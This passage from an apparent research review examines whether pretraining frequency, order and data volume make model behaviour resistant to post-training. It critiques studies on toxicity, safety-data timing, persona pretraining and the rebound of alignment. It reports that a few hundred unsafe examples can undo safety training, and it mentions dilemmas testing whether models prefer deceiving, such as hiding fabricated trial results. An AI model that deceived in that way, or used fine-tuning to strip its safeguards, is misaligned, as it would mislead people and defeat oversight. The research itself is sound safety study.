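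An older study that edited popular facts directly supports Krishnan and colleagues' finding. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) used ROME and MEMIT, two methods that find the weights involved in a fact and overwrite them. Edits to popular facts nearly always worked on the original prompt but failed more often when the question was worded differently. With ROME, success on rephrased questions was about 14 points below average for the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, and about 21 points below for those with the most connections in Wikidata. As in the biographies, popular facts changed where the method targeted them but survived elsewhere.

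The same study tested a Llama model on zsRE, the benchmark from which Krishnan and colleagues took their general facts. In 43% of the examples, the model didn't prefer the true answer to the false replacement even before editing, so there was little knowledge to overwrite. Rare facts can look easy to remove because the model hardly knew them.

### From facts to values and dispositions

Safety post-training is mostly meant to change how a model behaves, and it is harder to count how often a disposition appears in pretraining data than how often a fact does, such as the name of a capital city. For this reason, Merullo and colleagues left out associations like the one models make between pilots and men, since "pilot" does not determine "man" in the way that "France" determines "Paris" as its capital.

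Toxic language is the best-studied case. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still lead them to produce it. The paper asked whether models could fully forget the toxic text in their pretraining. On the entrenchment view, the more of this text there is, the harder it should be to forget.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They pretrained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, up to 25% of the data. Before post-training, more 4chan data made the models more toxic. Their toxicity score on prompts from the ToxiGen test rose from 41.4 without 4chan to 49.5 with 10%. After post-training, the models trained on more 4chan data were less toxic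 than those trained on less.

| Share of 4chan in pretraining | ToxiGen score after supervised fine-tuning | ToxiGen score after direct preference optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The difference is small for supervised fine-tuning, but direct preference optimization lowered the score by 22 points in the models with 10% 4chan data and by less than 3 in those with none. The benefit began to shrink above 15% 4chan data.

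Li and colleagues explain this by how cleanly a model represents toxicity. If a network has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, their directions overlap. The researchers measure a feature's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 for a feature that overlaps with no other and 1 for one that shares its direction with another. In a toy network, giving a rare feature more training data reduced its entanglement. In the OLMo models, linear probes also recognised toxic text about one percentage point better on average after pretraining with 4chan data. A less entangled direction is easier to suppress without affecting anything else. When Li and colleagues gently steered the models' internal states away from toxicity during text generation, the ToxiGen score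 was 36.3 with no 4chan data in pretraining and 16.3 with 10% 4chan data, while ordinary text prediction worsened by almost the same amount in both cases.

This fits the linear formulas that Merullo and colleagues found for frequent facts, since in both cases repetition makes what the model learned easier for researchers to work with. It is strong evidence against a general rule that the more often a model sees something, the less post-training can change it. But it comes from one disposition and from small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens. The scores also measure only what the models wrote, and the models with more 4chan in their pretraining recognised toxicity better. More exposure may therefore make a disposition easier to suppress but, as with the biographies, harder to erase, though Li and colleagues did not test erasure.

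## Order: whether early exposure matters apart from amount

Most evidence that earlier exposure makes learning more durable is also evidence that greater exposure does. Frequent concepts appear early in training, and in experiments that vary the starting time, an earlier start usually means more total exposure. To test order itself, researchers have to give two models the same material the same number of times and vary only when in training it appears.

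Even when the amount of exposure is fixed, changing its timing changes other things. Early material is followed by more training, which can overwrite it. The learning rate is usually higher early on, so each example moves the weights further. Early material is also often scattered through a huge amount of other text, whereas late material is concentrated in a short stage.

The claim that early exposure matters can also mean that early material lasts longer, that it generalises more widely, or that later learning builds on it more easily. Only the first of these is entrenchment. A model could apply an early value in many new situations and still lose it quickly when trained against it.

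### Safety data that starts later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data entered pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, example refusals and, in one version, harmful text with a special marker scattered through it. Some models got this data from the start, others got it after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and one group never got it. Before the safety data was introduced, the models trained only on text without harmful content.

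The researchers then generated answers in two ways. Standard decoding samples each token from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam, which needs the marker, generates ten continuations in parallel and discards the five that the model is most likely to follow with the marker. The best starting time depended on the decoding method.

| Test | Safest start, standard decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
| --- | --- | --- |
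| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Against attack strings optimised for each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

An early start made the models easier to steer with SafeBeam, but models with a delayed start often gave safer answers without SafeBeam. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models that started at 0%, especially with the marker. The early start therefore seems to have helped the models represent harm more distinctly without making their default answers safer.

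Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*) and Minder and colleagues both cite this work as showing that earlier is better. That fits the probe results and most of the SafeBeam results, but not the standard-decoding results.

The experiment also did not hold the amount of safety data fixed. Models trained on the mix with safety data for 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens, depending on when it was introduced. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. This is a good argument that more is not always better. However, safety could still peak at an intermediate amount, such as 240 or 480 billion tokens of the mix. Lowering the proportion of safety data in the models that started early, so that every model saw the same total, would have ruled out this explanation.

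### The same comments, spread out or saved for the end

Minder and colleagues came much closer to holding the amount fixed. Their method, synthetic persona pretraining, teaches a model values by inserting short first-person reflections into web documents. Another language model wrote each reflection in response to the passage before it, guided by a constitution (a written list of values and rules). About 10% of the documents got a reflection. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

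One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. The other trained on them only in midtraining, when the annotated documents were repeated and the loss covered only the reflections. Over all of pretraining, including midtraining, both models learned to predict exactly the same tokens. Each had 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens and went through the same post-training.

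The model with early reflections was better at choosing the one answer out of four that complied with the constitution, while the midtraining reflections had little effect. The early model also did better on dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as whether an AI should report or hide fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. On these dilemmas, it preferred risky options such as deception about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model. The difference was only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. On the harder constitution questions, the early model's lead grew from about 7 to 14 points.

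The results on the dilemmas are evidence that values learned throughout pretraining generalise more widely. But two scales are not enough to establish a trend, and the larger models also had about 51 million annotated documents, compared with 10 million for the smaller ones.

The midtraining model, however, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests) as well as the early model or slightly better, at both scales. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthened the refusals learned in post-training. A third model, which was trained on every reflection both throughout pretraining and again in midtraining, did well on both values and jailbreaks, but it had twice the exposure.

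Even with the tokens matched, the early and midtraining models differed in more than timing. The midtraining model was trained on its reflections at a lower learning rate and separately from the surrounding documents. The second difference may matter a good deal. When the researchers kept the reflections throughout the pretraining of smaller models but left the text of harmful documents out of the loss, the result was close to that of an ordinary model on the constitution questions. Part of the early model's lead may therefore come from learning the documents and the reflections together.

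The lead also depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues had written 300,000 new example answers in which the assistant has the same values and reflective voice as the character in the pretraining text. They call the resulting link between character and assistant "persona binding". When they used the prompts' original answers instead, the early reflections no longer gave an advantage on the dilemmas. Results on the constitution questions depended much less on whether the answers matched the character.

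The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, to see what the assistant could draw from pretraining alone. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, on average. A model without reflections never cited it, but its training had never included that article, so the comparison shows an effect of exposure rather than order.

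The failure of binding is more informative about the comparison with a first language. An entrenched habit should intrude while the learner is practising something else, as German habits did for the psychologist who had spoken English for thirty years. But in these models, ordinary example answers kept the early values from showing in the dilemmas, even though the answers did not contradict those values.

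It is less clear whether the early values last longer. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas. The models with early reflections were still ahead, but they had been ahead before, so this doesn't show that they lost less. They also stayed ahead when the researchers removed the internal direction that refusals depend on. Resistance to jailbreaks was fragile in all the models. The chemistry training raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections didn't clearly protect against this. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the chemistry data kept the rate at about 2%.

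### One pass through the data, split between two stages

Feng and colleagues measured how much of a specialised skill survives later training. They trained each model first on general web text, then on a smaller specialised dataset, and finally on a dataset about a different subject. In their main example, a model with 135 million weights trained on music data and then on chemistry data.

In the fixed-budget version, every model trained on the music data exactly once. The researchers mixed a share $\lambda$ of it into pretraining and kept the rest for post-training. With 300 million music tokens and $\lambda = 0.25$, for example, 75 million went into pretraining and 225 million into post-training. Models with a higher $\lambda$ were worse at predicting music right after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry training.

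This is the best available evidence that timing affects how long learning lasts. All the models had the same exposure to music, and recency should have favored the models that retained less, because those that retained the most were trained on more of their music much earlier.

Feng and colleagues place the optimum between all-early and all-late exposure. This makes sense as a compromise between performance before and after further training. If only retention matters, their description suggests that all-early exposure is best, since they report that retention improved consistently as $\lambda$ rose.

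They also ran a version in which post-training continued until the models stopped improving. Early exposure made almost no difference to the music loss right after post-training, but the models with more early exposure still did better after the chemistry stage. These models also had more exposure in total, so the experiment doesn't meet the standard, but it shows that a test at the end of post-training can miss a difference that appears only later.

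When the amount was free to vary, early exposure also helped in all four dataset combinations that the researchers tried at 135 million weights. At 1 billion weights, early exposure to instructions from the FLAN collection did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the specialised skill and learning the next one, but early exposure to Tulu 3, a more recent instruction collection, did.

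A test on a public model gives a similar result. Feng and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B further on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at 50,000 of its earlier fine-tuning examples. Among examples the fine-tuned model had handled equally well before the chemistry training, those that were already easy for the pretrained model to predict were forgotten about a quarter as much as those that were unfamiliar to it. An example can be familiar because similar text was frequent, because it is simple, or because the model saw it early, so this result can't isolate the effect of order.

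In all these experiments, "early" means during pretraining rather than near its beginning. Music made up at most about 3% of the pretraining text and was mixed with general text, whereas post-training used music alone. The benefit of early exposure might come from this mixing and have little to do with timing.

### How an absent feature stays absent

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a simplified network in which every feature depends on two weights in a row. For an input $x$, the network's output is $w_1 w_2 x$, and the correct output is $ax$. The loss is the squared error, and its gradients are

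$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = 2(w_1w_2-a)\,w_2\,x^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 2(w_1w_2-a)\,w_1\,x^2$$

The gradient for each weight has the other weight as a factor, so if both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, however large the error is. Training therefore can't change either weight or create the feature.

Now suppose only music activates this feature. In general web text, $x$ is then always zero, so ordinary pretraining never develops the feature. Post-training on music doesn't develop it either, and the model has to adapt by changing features it shares with other text. Chemistry training then changes those shared features again, and the model gets worse at music. If pretraining included some music, the model can already have a separate music feature. Chemistry text doesn't activate that feature, so $x = 0$, both gradients are zero, and the feature doesn't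 change.

The amount of music this takes depends on the feature's strength. If music makes up a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data and the feature has strength $\beta$ in music, its strength in the mixture is $\alpha\beta$. Like the simplified network of Springer and colleagues, this one learns strong features first, so $\alpha\beta$ has to be large enough for the network to learn the feature before pretraining ends.

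The argument depends on the weights being exactly zero. The results below show the behaviour for different starting values, with $a = 1$, $x = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and two equal weights.

| Starting value of both weights | Steps until they pass 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 23 |
| 0.0001 | 48 |
| 0 | never |

If both starting weights are a hundred times smaller, the feature starts 10,000 times weaker and takes about twice as long to appear, but it still appears. Feng and colleagues start pretraining with tiny weights but replace them with exact zeros when they analyze post-training. Real networks are unlikely to contain such exact zeros, and their features share weights. A safer reading for real networks is that new features develop slowly, and a short post-training stage may end before they appear.

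The final theorem states that models without early exposure forget more, but its assumptions, as printed, contradict each other. Let a shared feature have strength $p$ in general text and $m$ in music. One assumption is that $m - p > 2\beta$. Another requires a mixture in which the music feature is stronger than the shared one, so that $\alpha\beta > (1-\alpha)p + \alpha m$. Since $p$ can't be negative, $m$ is more than $2\beta$ and the right-hand side is more than $2\alpha\beta$, so no mixture satisfies both assumptions. The two steps worked through above still hold because they don't need these assumptions.

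Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not describe resistance. The music feature survives the chemistry training because that training does not act on it. Safety post-training that deliberately activates an unwanted concept would have $x \neq 0$, and the analysis gives no reason to expect an early feature to survive in that case.

### Repeating scarce data

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found that specialised data can help more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens and replaced up to 5% of the general text with music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each specialised dataset had only about 300 million tokens, so pretraining repeated it many times. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same dataset. Early exposure lowered the final loss on new specialised text by 2.0% for music, 1.5%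 for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, and models with early exposure kept more of their general ability during fine-tuning.

With a 5% share, the model had already seen the dataset about 33 times before fine-tuning began, so the amounts of exposure were far from equal. Baek and colleagues can reply that more passes at the end would not have helped. They fine-tuned every model until its results on unseen text stopped improving, and after roughly five passes those results began to worsen because the model was memorising the data. Dozens of passes did much less harm when mixed with general text. A pass in pretraining therefore has a different effect from a pass in fine-tuning, which makes it hard to define "the same amount" of exposure.

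With a smaller music dataset (30 million tokens), a late start was better. Baek and colleagues took a model that had trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and made music 1% of its last 20 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it did better than the models trained on music from the beginning, including those with a 0.1% share. One per cent of 20 billion tokens and 0.1% of 200 billion are both 200 million, or nearly seven passes through the dataset, so this comparison meets the fixed-amount standard, although they don't present it that way.

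That is one result on one dataset, and it measures how well the models learned the music, not how long they retained it. Still, it supports the suspicion that mixing matters more than timing, since the best model was trained on the music late, but in small amounts mixed with general text.

### Traces of the most recent training

If order had no lasting effect, a model's internal activity should not reveal when it learned something. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one after the other. The sets were the same size, and the model trained on each five times. Random strings replaced the people's names so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about them in pretraining.

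The average internal states for the six sets lined up in the order of training. A linear probe could distinguish the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people who weren't in the probe's training data. So the order of training affects the model's internal states even when the amount of exposure is the same.

The trace mostly reflects recency. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old set again, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on a set for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it toward that end, so the model's internal states don't fully separate more training from more recent training. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the trace persists because it doesn't interfere with training, so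 nothing pushes the model to remove it. They did not test whether the early facts were harder to overwrite than the late ones.

Order can also make little difference. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared Pythia models trained on the same sequences in random order or in one of three orders based on linguistic difficulty, so the amount of exposure was identical. All the models went through the same broad phases of learning. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the difference shrank in the larger ones. Sorting by difficulty also changed when text from different sources appeared in training, so the orders differed in more than difficulty.

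### Building on what came first

A network may represent early features more strongly than later ones even when it has learned both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave small networks a list of 32 ones and zeros and two tasks. The easy task was to copy one of the digits, and the hard task was to tell whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned the easy task quickly and the hard one much more slowly, but eventually made no mistakes on either.

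In the layer before the output, however, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variation in activity and the hard one for only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of this work. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it, so learning order explains only part of the difference. Another part arises because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its activity over more directions. Frequency had a similar effect. A feature present in half of the examples was represented more strongly than an equally difficult one present in a tenth of them.

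These experiments don't quite hold the amount of training fixed either, because the feature that came first had a training period to itself. But the networks performed both tasks perfectly by the end, so the difference in strength can't simply reflect how well they had learned each task.

A stronger representation affects what the network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' internal states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature. If language models behave the same way, then when a post-training example fits both an old concept and a newer one, they may link it to the old one. But this test compared an easy feature with a hard one, and Lampinen and colleagues did not repeat it with two features that differed only in order.

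Early learning can also impair later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias, a lasting loss of performance on later data caused by training on something else first. They trained small image-recognition networks to memorise random labels for 30,000 steps, then trained them for another 120,000 steps, three quarters on the real task and the rest on new random labels. Narrow networks were permanently worse at the real task than networks that had started with it. In sufficiently wide networks, the difference almost disappeared.

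Memorising the original random labels did this damage even though the networks no longer reproduced those labels well by the end. A network can therefore have trouble learning a new task without retaining the old one. The narrow networks also reused more of the same units for the real task, which may be why they had trouble learning it. The networks that had started with the real task had seen somewhat more of it, but all the networks trained until they stopped improving, so the extra exposure probably doesn't explain the gap.

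The evidence from language models is weaker. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. These models predicted English less well than models that started with English. But English made up 87.5% of training in the models that started with it and 37.5% in the others. Constantinescu and colleagues, who gave their models equal amounts of each language, found no such disadvantage from learning English late.

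Harwani and Zheng's proposed remedy has the same problem. They replaced 30% of all training steps with English text, including steps in the first half, and the models' English improved. The replacement steps reused text from the existing English data, but they raised the English share of training from 37.5% to about 56%. The improvement may therefore come from earlier exposure to English, more exposure, or both.

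Order matters less in larger models for some effects and more for others. Harwani and Zheng found that widening their image networks removed the difficulty of learning late material, and larger Pythia models were also less sensitive to order. In the models of Minder and colleagues, however, early values had a much larger advantage on unfamiliar dilemmas at the larger scale. These trends are compatible, because a large model may have enough capacity to learn late material well and still apply early material more widely.

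## Data volume: why fine-tuned models drift back toward pretraining behaviour

Pretraining might be hard to override simply because there is so much of it, regardless of how often or early any one concept appeared. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation of this kind called elasticity, which consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible texts. Rebound is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to that distribution when trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more fine-tuning it had.

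Here, "alignment" means fine-tuning toward wanted behaviour, and "inverse alignment" means reversing it. A model is elastic if a simple procedure can return it close to its starting point using far less data than the alignment took.

### Training as compression

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression: a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives a token probability $p$, a program can use that prediction to store the token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. This number of bits is the token's pretraining loss in different units. The compression rate of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length.

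Ji and colleagues apply this to an idealised model. Every text is a string of zeros and ones, and the possible strings form a branching tree. The model learns the tree perfectly down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. Down to that depth, the probability of each branch is an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes:

$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}$$

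Here $D_1$ is the pretraining text, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small new dataset that disturbs the model. To compare datasets, the paper subtracts $\log M$ from each compression rate, where $M$ is the number of endpoints of the tree. A model that treats all endpoints as equally likely then has a normalised compression rate of zero, and lower values mean a better fit.

Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the normalised rates of the pretraining and alignment data. The theorem states that when $k$ is very large and $l$ very small,

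$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides have the same order of magnitude. As new data comes in, the fit to the smaller dataset changes about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the larger one, and in the opposite direction.

The factor $k$ comes from the difference in dataset size. Before the disturbance, the weighted average is the best possible code for the two datasets together. A small change near this optimum hardly affects their total encoded length, so any bits saved on one dataset must be added to the other. The pretraining text has $k$ times as many tokens, so its change in bits per token is $1/k$ as large.

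Suppose a model had a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a hundred million tokens of alignment data, so that $k$ is 10,000. If a disturbance changes the loss on the pretraining data by $10^{-10}$ per token, the loss on the alignment data changes by about $10^{-6}$ per token. Summed over each dataset, both changes come to about 100. These numbers illustrate orders of magnitude and are not a forecast for any real model. The value of $k$ depends on what counts as alignment data. For Olmo 3, it is about 135 if all post-training data counts, but would be about 3,400 if only safety data counts and makes up 4% of the post-training tokens.

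Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, representing the larger dataset, stretches less. The analogy captures only the inverse relation between a dataset's size and how much the model's fit to it changes. Both springs get longer, whereas the fit improves for one dataset and worsens for the other. A stretched spring also snaps back when released, but an aligned model doesn't change until someone trains it again.

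### What the theorem leaves out

According to Ji and colleagues, the fit to the pretraining text improves and the fit to the alignment data worsens. Their proof doesn't support this. In the step that determines the signs of these changes, they simplify $kx_1 + x_2$ to $kx_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the probabilities of a branch in the two datasets. The dropped term is as large as the result, and restoring it reverses both signs but leaves the factor $k$ in place. The signs reverse because the mixture is already almost pure pretraining text. Unrelated new data can hardly bring it closer to pretraining, but can shift a little probability to everything that pretraining made unlikely, including the aligned answers. The signs would be as claimed if the new data resembled the pretraining text, but then the content of that data would be causing the change.

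The theorem also predicts very small effects. In the proof, the change in the alignment data's loss is $|D_3|/|D_1|$, up to a constant. In the example above, fine-tuning on a million new tokens would change the loss by about a millionth. Real fine-tuning can undo safety training with a few hundred examples, so some other mechanism must cause most of that effect.

The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the formula includes the sizes of the datasets but not their order, so it treats pretraining followed by alignment the same as the reverse. A real model trains on one dataset after another, and the latest can have an effect far out of proportion to its share of the data. Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of two languages, one after the other. If training worked like joint compression, the models should have kept both languages, but they lost the first almost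 completely.

Data volume could still matter because post-training follows pretraining and is much shorter. It also often uses a low learning rate, so an aligned model may have moved only a little from its pretrained state. That would explain why reversing alignment takes little training, even if nothing pulls the model back toward pretraining.

### Forward and inverse alignment

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by comparing how easily a model returns to its earlier behaviour with how easily it moves to its later behaviour. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a single pass through a dataset, saved a snapshot after each third of the data, and had every snapshot answer prompts outside the training set. They then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones (forward alignment) and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones (inverse alignment).

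The experiment used three base models (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B) and three datasets (Alpaca for instruction following, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and BeaverTails for safety). Training loss was lower for inverse alignment than for forward alignment in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 going from the third snapshot back to the first and 0.235 going forward. On BeaverTails, the same model's losses were 0.285 and 0.288.

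The two directions in these pairs use different training data, which weakens the comparison. If an early snapshot's answers are simpler or more repetitive, any model will have a lower loss on them. But the published losses also allow a fairer comparison, because the first and third snapshots both trained on the second's answers.

| Loss on the second snapshot's answers (forward / inverse) | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | BeaverTails |
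| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 0.202 / 0.195 | 0.207 / 0.172 | 0.281 / 0.265 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.196 / 0.215 | 0.183 / 0.154 | 0.244 / 0.232 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.257 / 0.227 | 0.226 / 0.210 | 0.216 / 0.201 |

Going back is still easier in eight of nine cases, so easier data can't be the whole explanation.

Prior exposure remains a good explanation. The third snapshot has already passed through the second snapshot's state and trained on everything the second had seen, while the first snapshot still has a third of the data to learn. The third should therefore learn the second's answers more easily than the first does, even if nothing draws it toward pretraining.

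Ji and colleagues consider a related objection, that ordinary transfer learning explains their results. They argue that if it did, the second snapshot would learn the third's answers more easily than the first snapshot does, and they say it doesn't. But in their results it does in seven of nine cases, and both exceptions are on Alpaca, the dataset they chose as their example. A better control would train the third snapshot on answers that differ from its own as much as the earlier snapshots' answers do, but that come from a model whose state it has never passed through. Without that control, the experiment shows that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one, which is a weaker claim than resistance to alignment.

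### How quickly safety training comes undone

The rebound experiments are more convincing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (positive film reviews or safe answers from BeaverTails) and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (negative reviews or unsafe answers). Models with more positive training scored better at first, but after a small amount of negative training their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off. On the film reviews, Llama2-7B showed the same pattern when the negative stage used direct preference optimization or one of three other preference and reinforcement-learning methods.

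Cross-entropy loss produces the largest gradients where a model gives the target a low probability, so training on unsafe examples should reduce safety fastest in the model with the most safety training. This explains why that model loses its safety advantage, but not why it becomes less safe than models with less safety training.

In another test, they used the KL divergence to measure how far each model was from its pretrained version. This measure is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. They then trained the models on unsafe answers until the distance fell below 0.01.

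| Safe examples | Llama2-7B: distance after safety training | Llama2-7B: unsafe examples needed | Gemma-2B: distance after safety training | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

The best evidence for rebound comes from Llama2-7B. Ten times as much safety training moved the model further from its pretrained version, but it then took 24% fewer unsafe examples to return it to that version.

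In safety training, the first 1,000 safe examples moved Llama2-7B by 0.21, and the next 9,000 moved it by only 0.06 more. It took 961 unsafe examples to undo 1,000 safe ones, which hardly meets the requirement that undoing the training take far less data. With 10,000 safe examples, the result meets the requirement, but mainly because most of those examples had barely moved the model.

The theorem doesn't predict this pattern. In its formula, the damage to the alignment data from a given disturbance depends on the amount of pretraining data and hardly at all on the amount of alignment data. In the spring comparison, more alignment data should even make the spring stiffer.

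Training on unsafe answers would also make an aligned model behave more like the pretrained model even if it had no tendency to revert, because a pretrained model that has never learned to refuse will answer many harmful requests. Ji and colleagues partly address this problem by reversing the film-review experiment. Models first trained on negative reviews became more positive after later training on positive ones, and again changed faster if the first stage had been longer. The effect is therefore not specific to unwanted behaviour, but the second stage still trained the models to reverse the change made by the first.

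### Larger models and longer pretraining

If the volume of pretraining data causes rebound, models pretrained on more data should rebound more strongly. Ji and colleagues tested this with checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, trained on 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. At 0.1 trillion, negative training had almost no effect. At 0.5 trillion, the effect was clear, and with more pretraining the first drop became faster and the later decline slower. Rebound also increased with model size in Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights.

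The experiment measured the damage to the aligned behaviour but not the fit to the pretraining text, so it doesn't confirm the theorem's prediction that the ratio between the two changes grows with pretraining, even though it appears to. The damage alone should shrink as pretraining grows, because the new data becomes a smaller share of the whole.

Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to weight changes, which offers a simpler explanation. An aligned model with more pretraining would then lose its safety training sooner. It would also lose more of what it learned in pretraining, contrary to the idea that a large dataset protects what the model learned from it. Measuring the loss on pretraining text during inverse alignment could distinguish the two explanations. The loss should fall or barely change under elasticity, but rise under sensitivity.

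The TinyLlama checkpoints, like the published OLMo ones, come from a single run and may also differ in learning rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining makes later fine-tuning less successful. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also matters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared nine versions of a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, combining three levels of weight decay with three learning rates. At every learning rate, the versions with more weight decay did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. How well a model adapts therefore depends on its pretraining settings as well as the amount of pretraining.

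### Reversal without a pull toward pretraining

An independent test reproduced the reversal but not its dependence on the amount of alignment training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, regardless of how long the safety training had lasted. They also trained models on harmful advice, which made them misbehave broadly, and a few steps of training on good advice then removed most of the misbehaviour.

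Their explanation needs no reference to pretraining. They split the push on a token's score, target probability minus current probability, into two separate forces. The training data supplies one, and the model's current probabilities supply the other, the rebound force. In the simplest case, with a single token and no effect of one token's training on another's score, the rebound force is

$$-s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2$$

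where $s$ is the probability of a safe answer, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ among safe and unsafe answers. Suppose 90% of answers are safe and all of those begin with the same word, while unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten first words. The force is then $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$, a strong push away from safety. If the safe answers are also spread over ten words, it is only $-0.08$.

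Uniform safety training should therefore be easier to undo. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests: a single stock refusal, a choice of ten stock refusals, answers written by another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models with more uniform training lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. This was also true when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset that has little to do with safety.

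This is better evidence for an internal tendency to revert than the original experiments provide, but the tendency depends on how varied the safety data is. All four sets had the same number of requests but probably different numbers of tokens, since stock refusals are likely to be shorter than full answers. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, and they claim only that the results are consistent with their theory. They recommend varied safety data, whereas Ji and colleagues recommend giving different alignment goals similar amounts of data.

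Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, started from elasticity and asked which harmless examples triggered it. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 of 15,000 ordinary instructions, choosing those that would change the model most, those that would change it by a typical amount, or a random sample. They then measured how often attacks on the fine-tuned models succeeded, and how far the models were from their pretrained and aligned versions.

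| Model and examples | Successful attacks | Distance from pretrained version | Distance from aligned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest change | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, typical change | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, largest change | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, typical change | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

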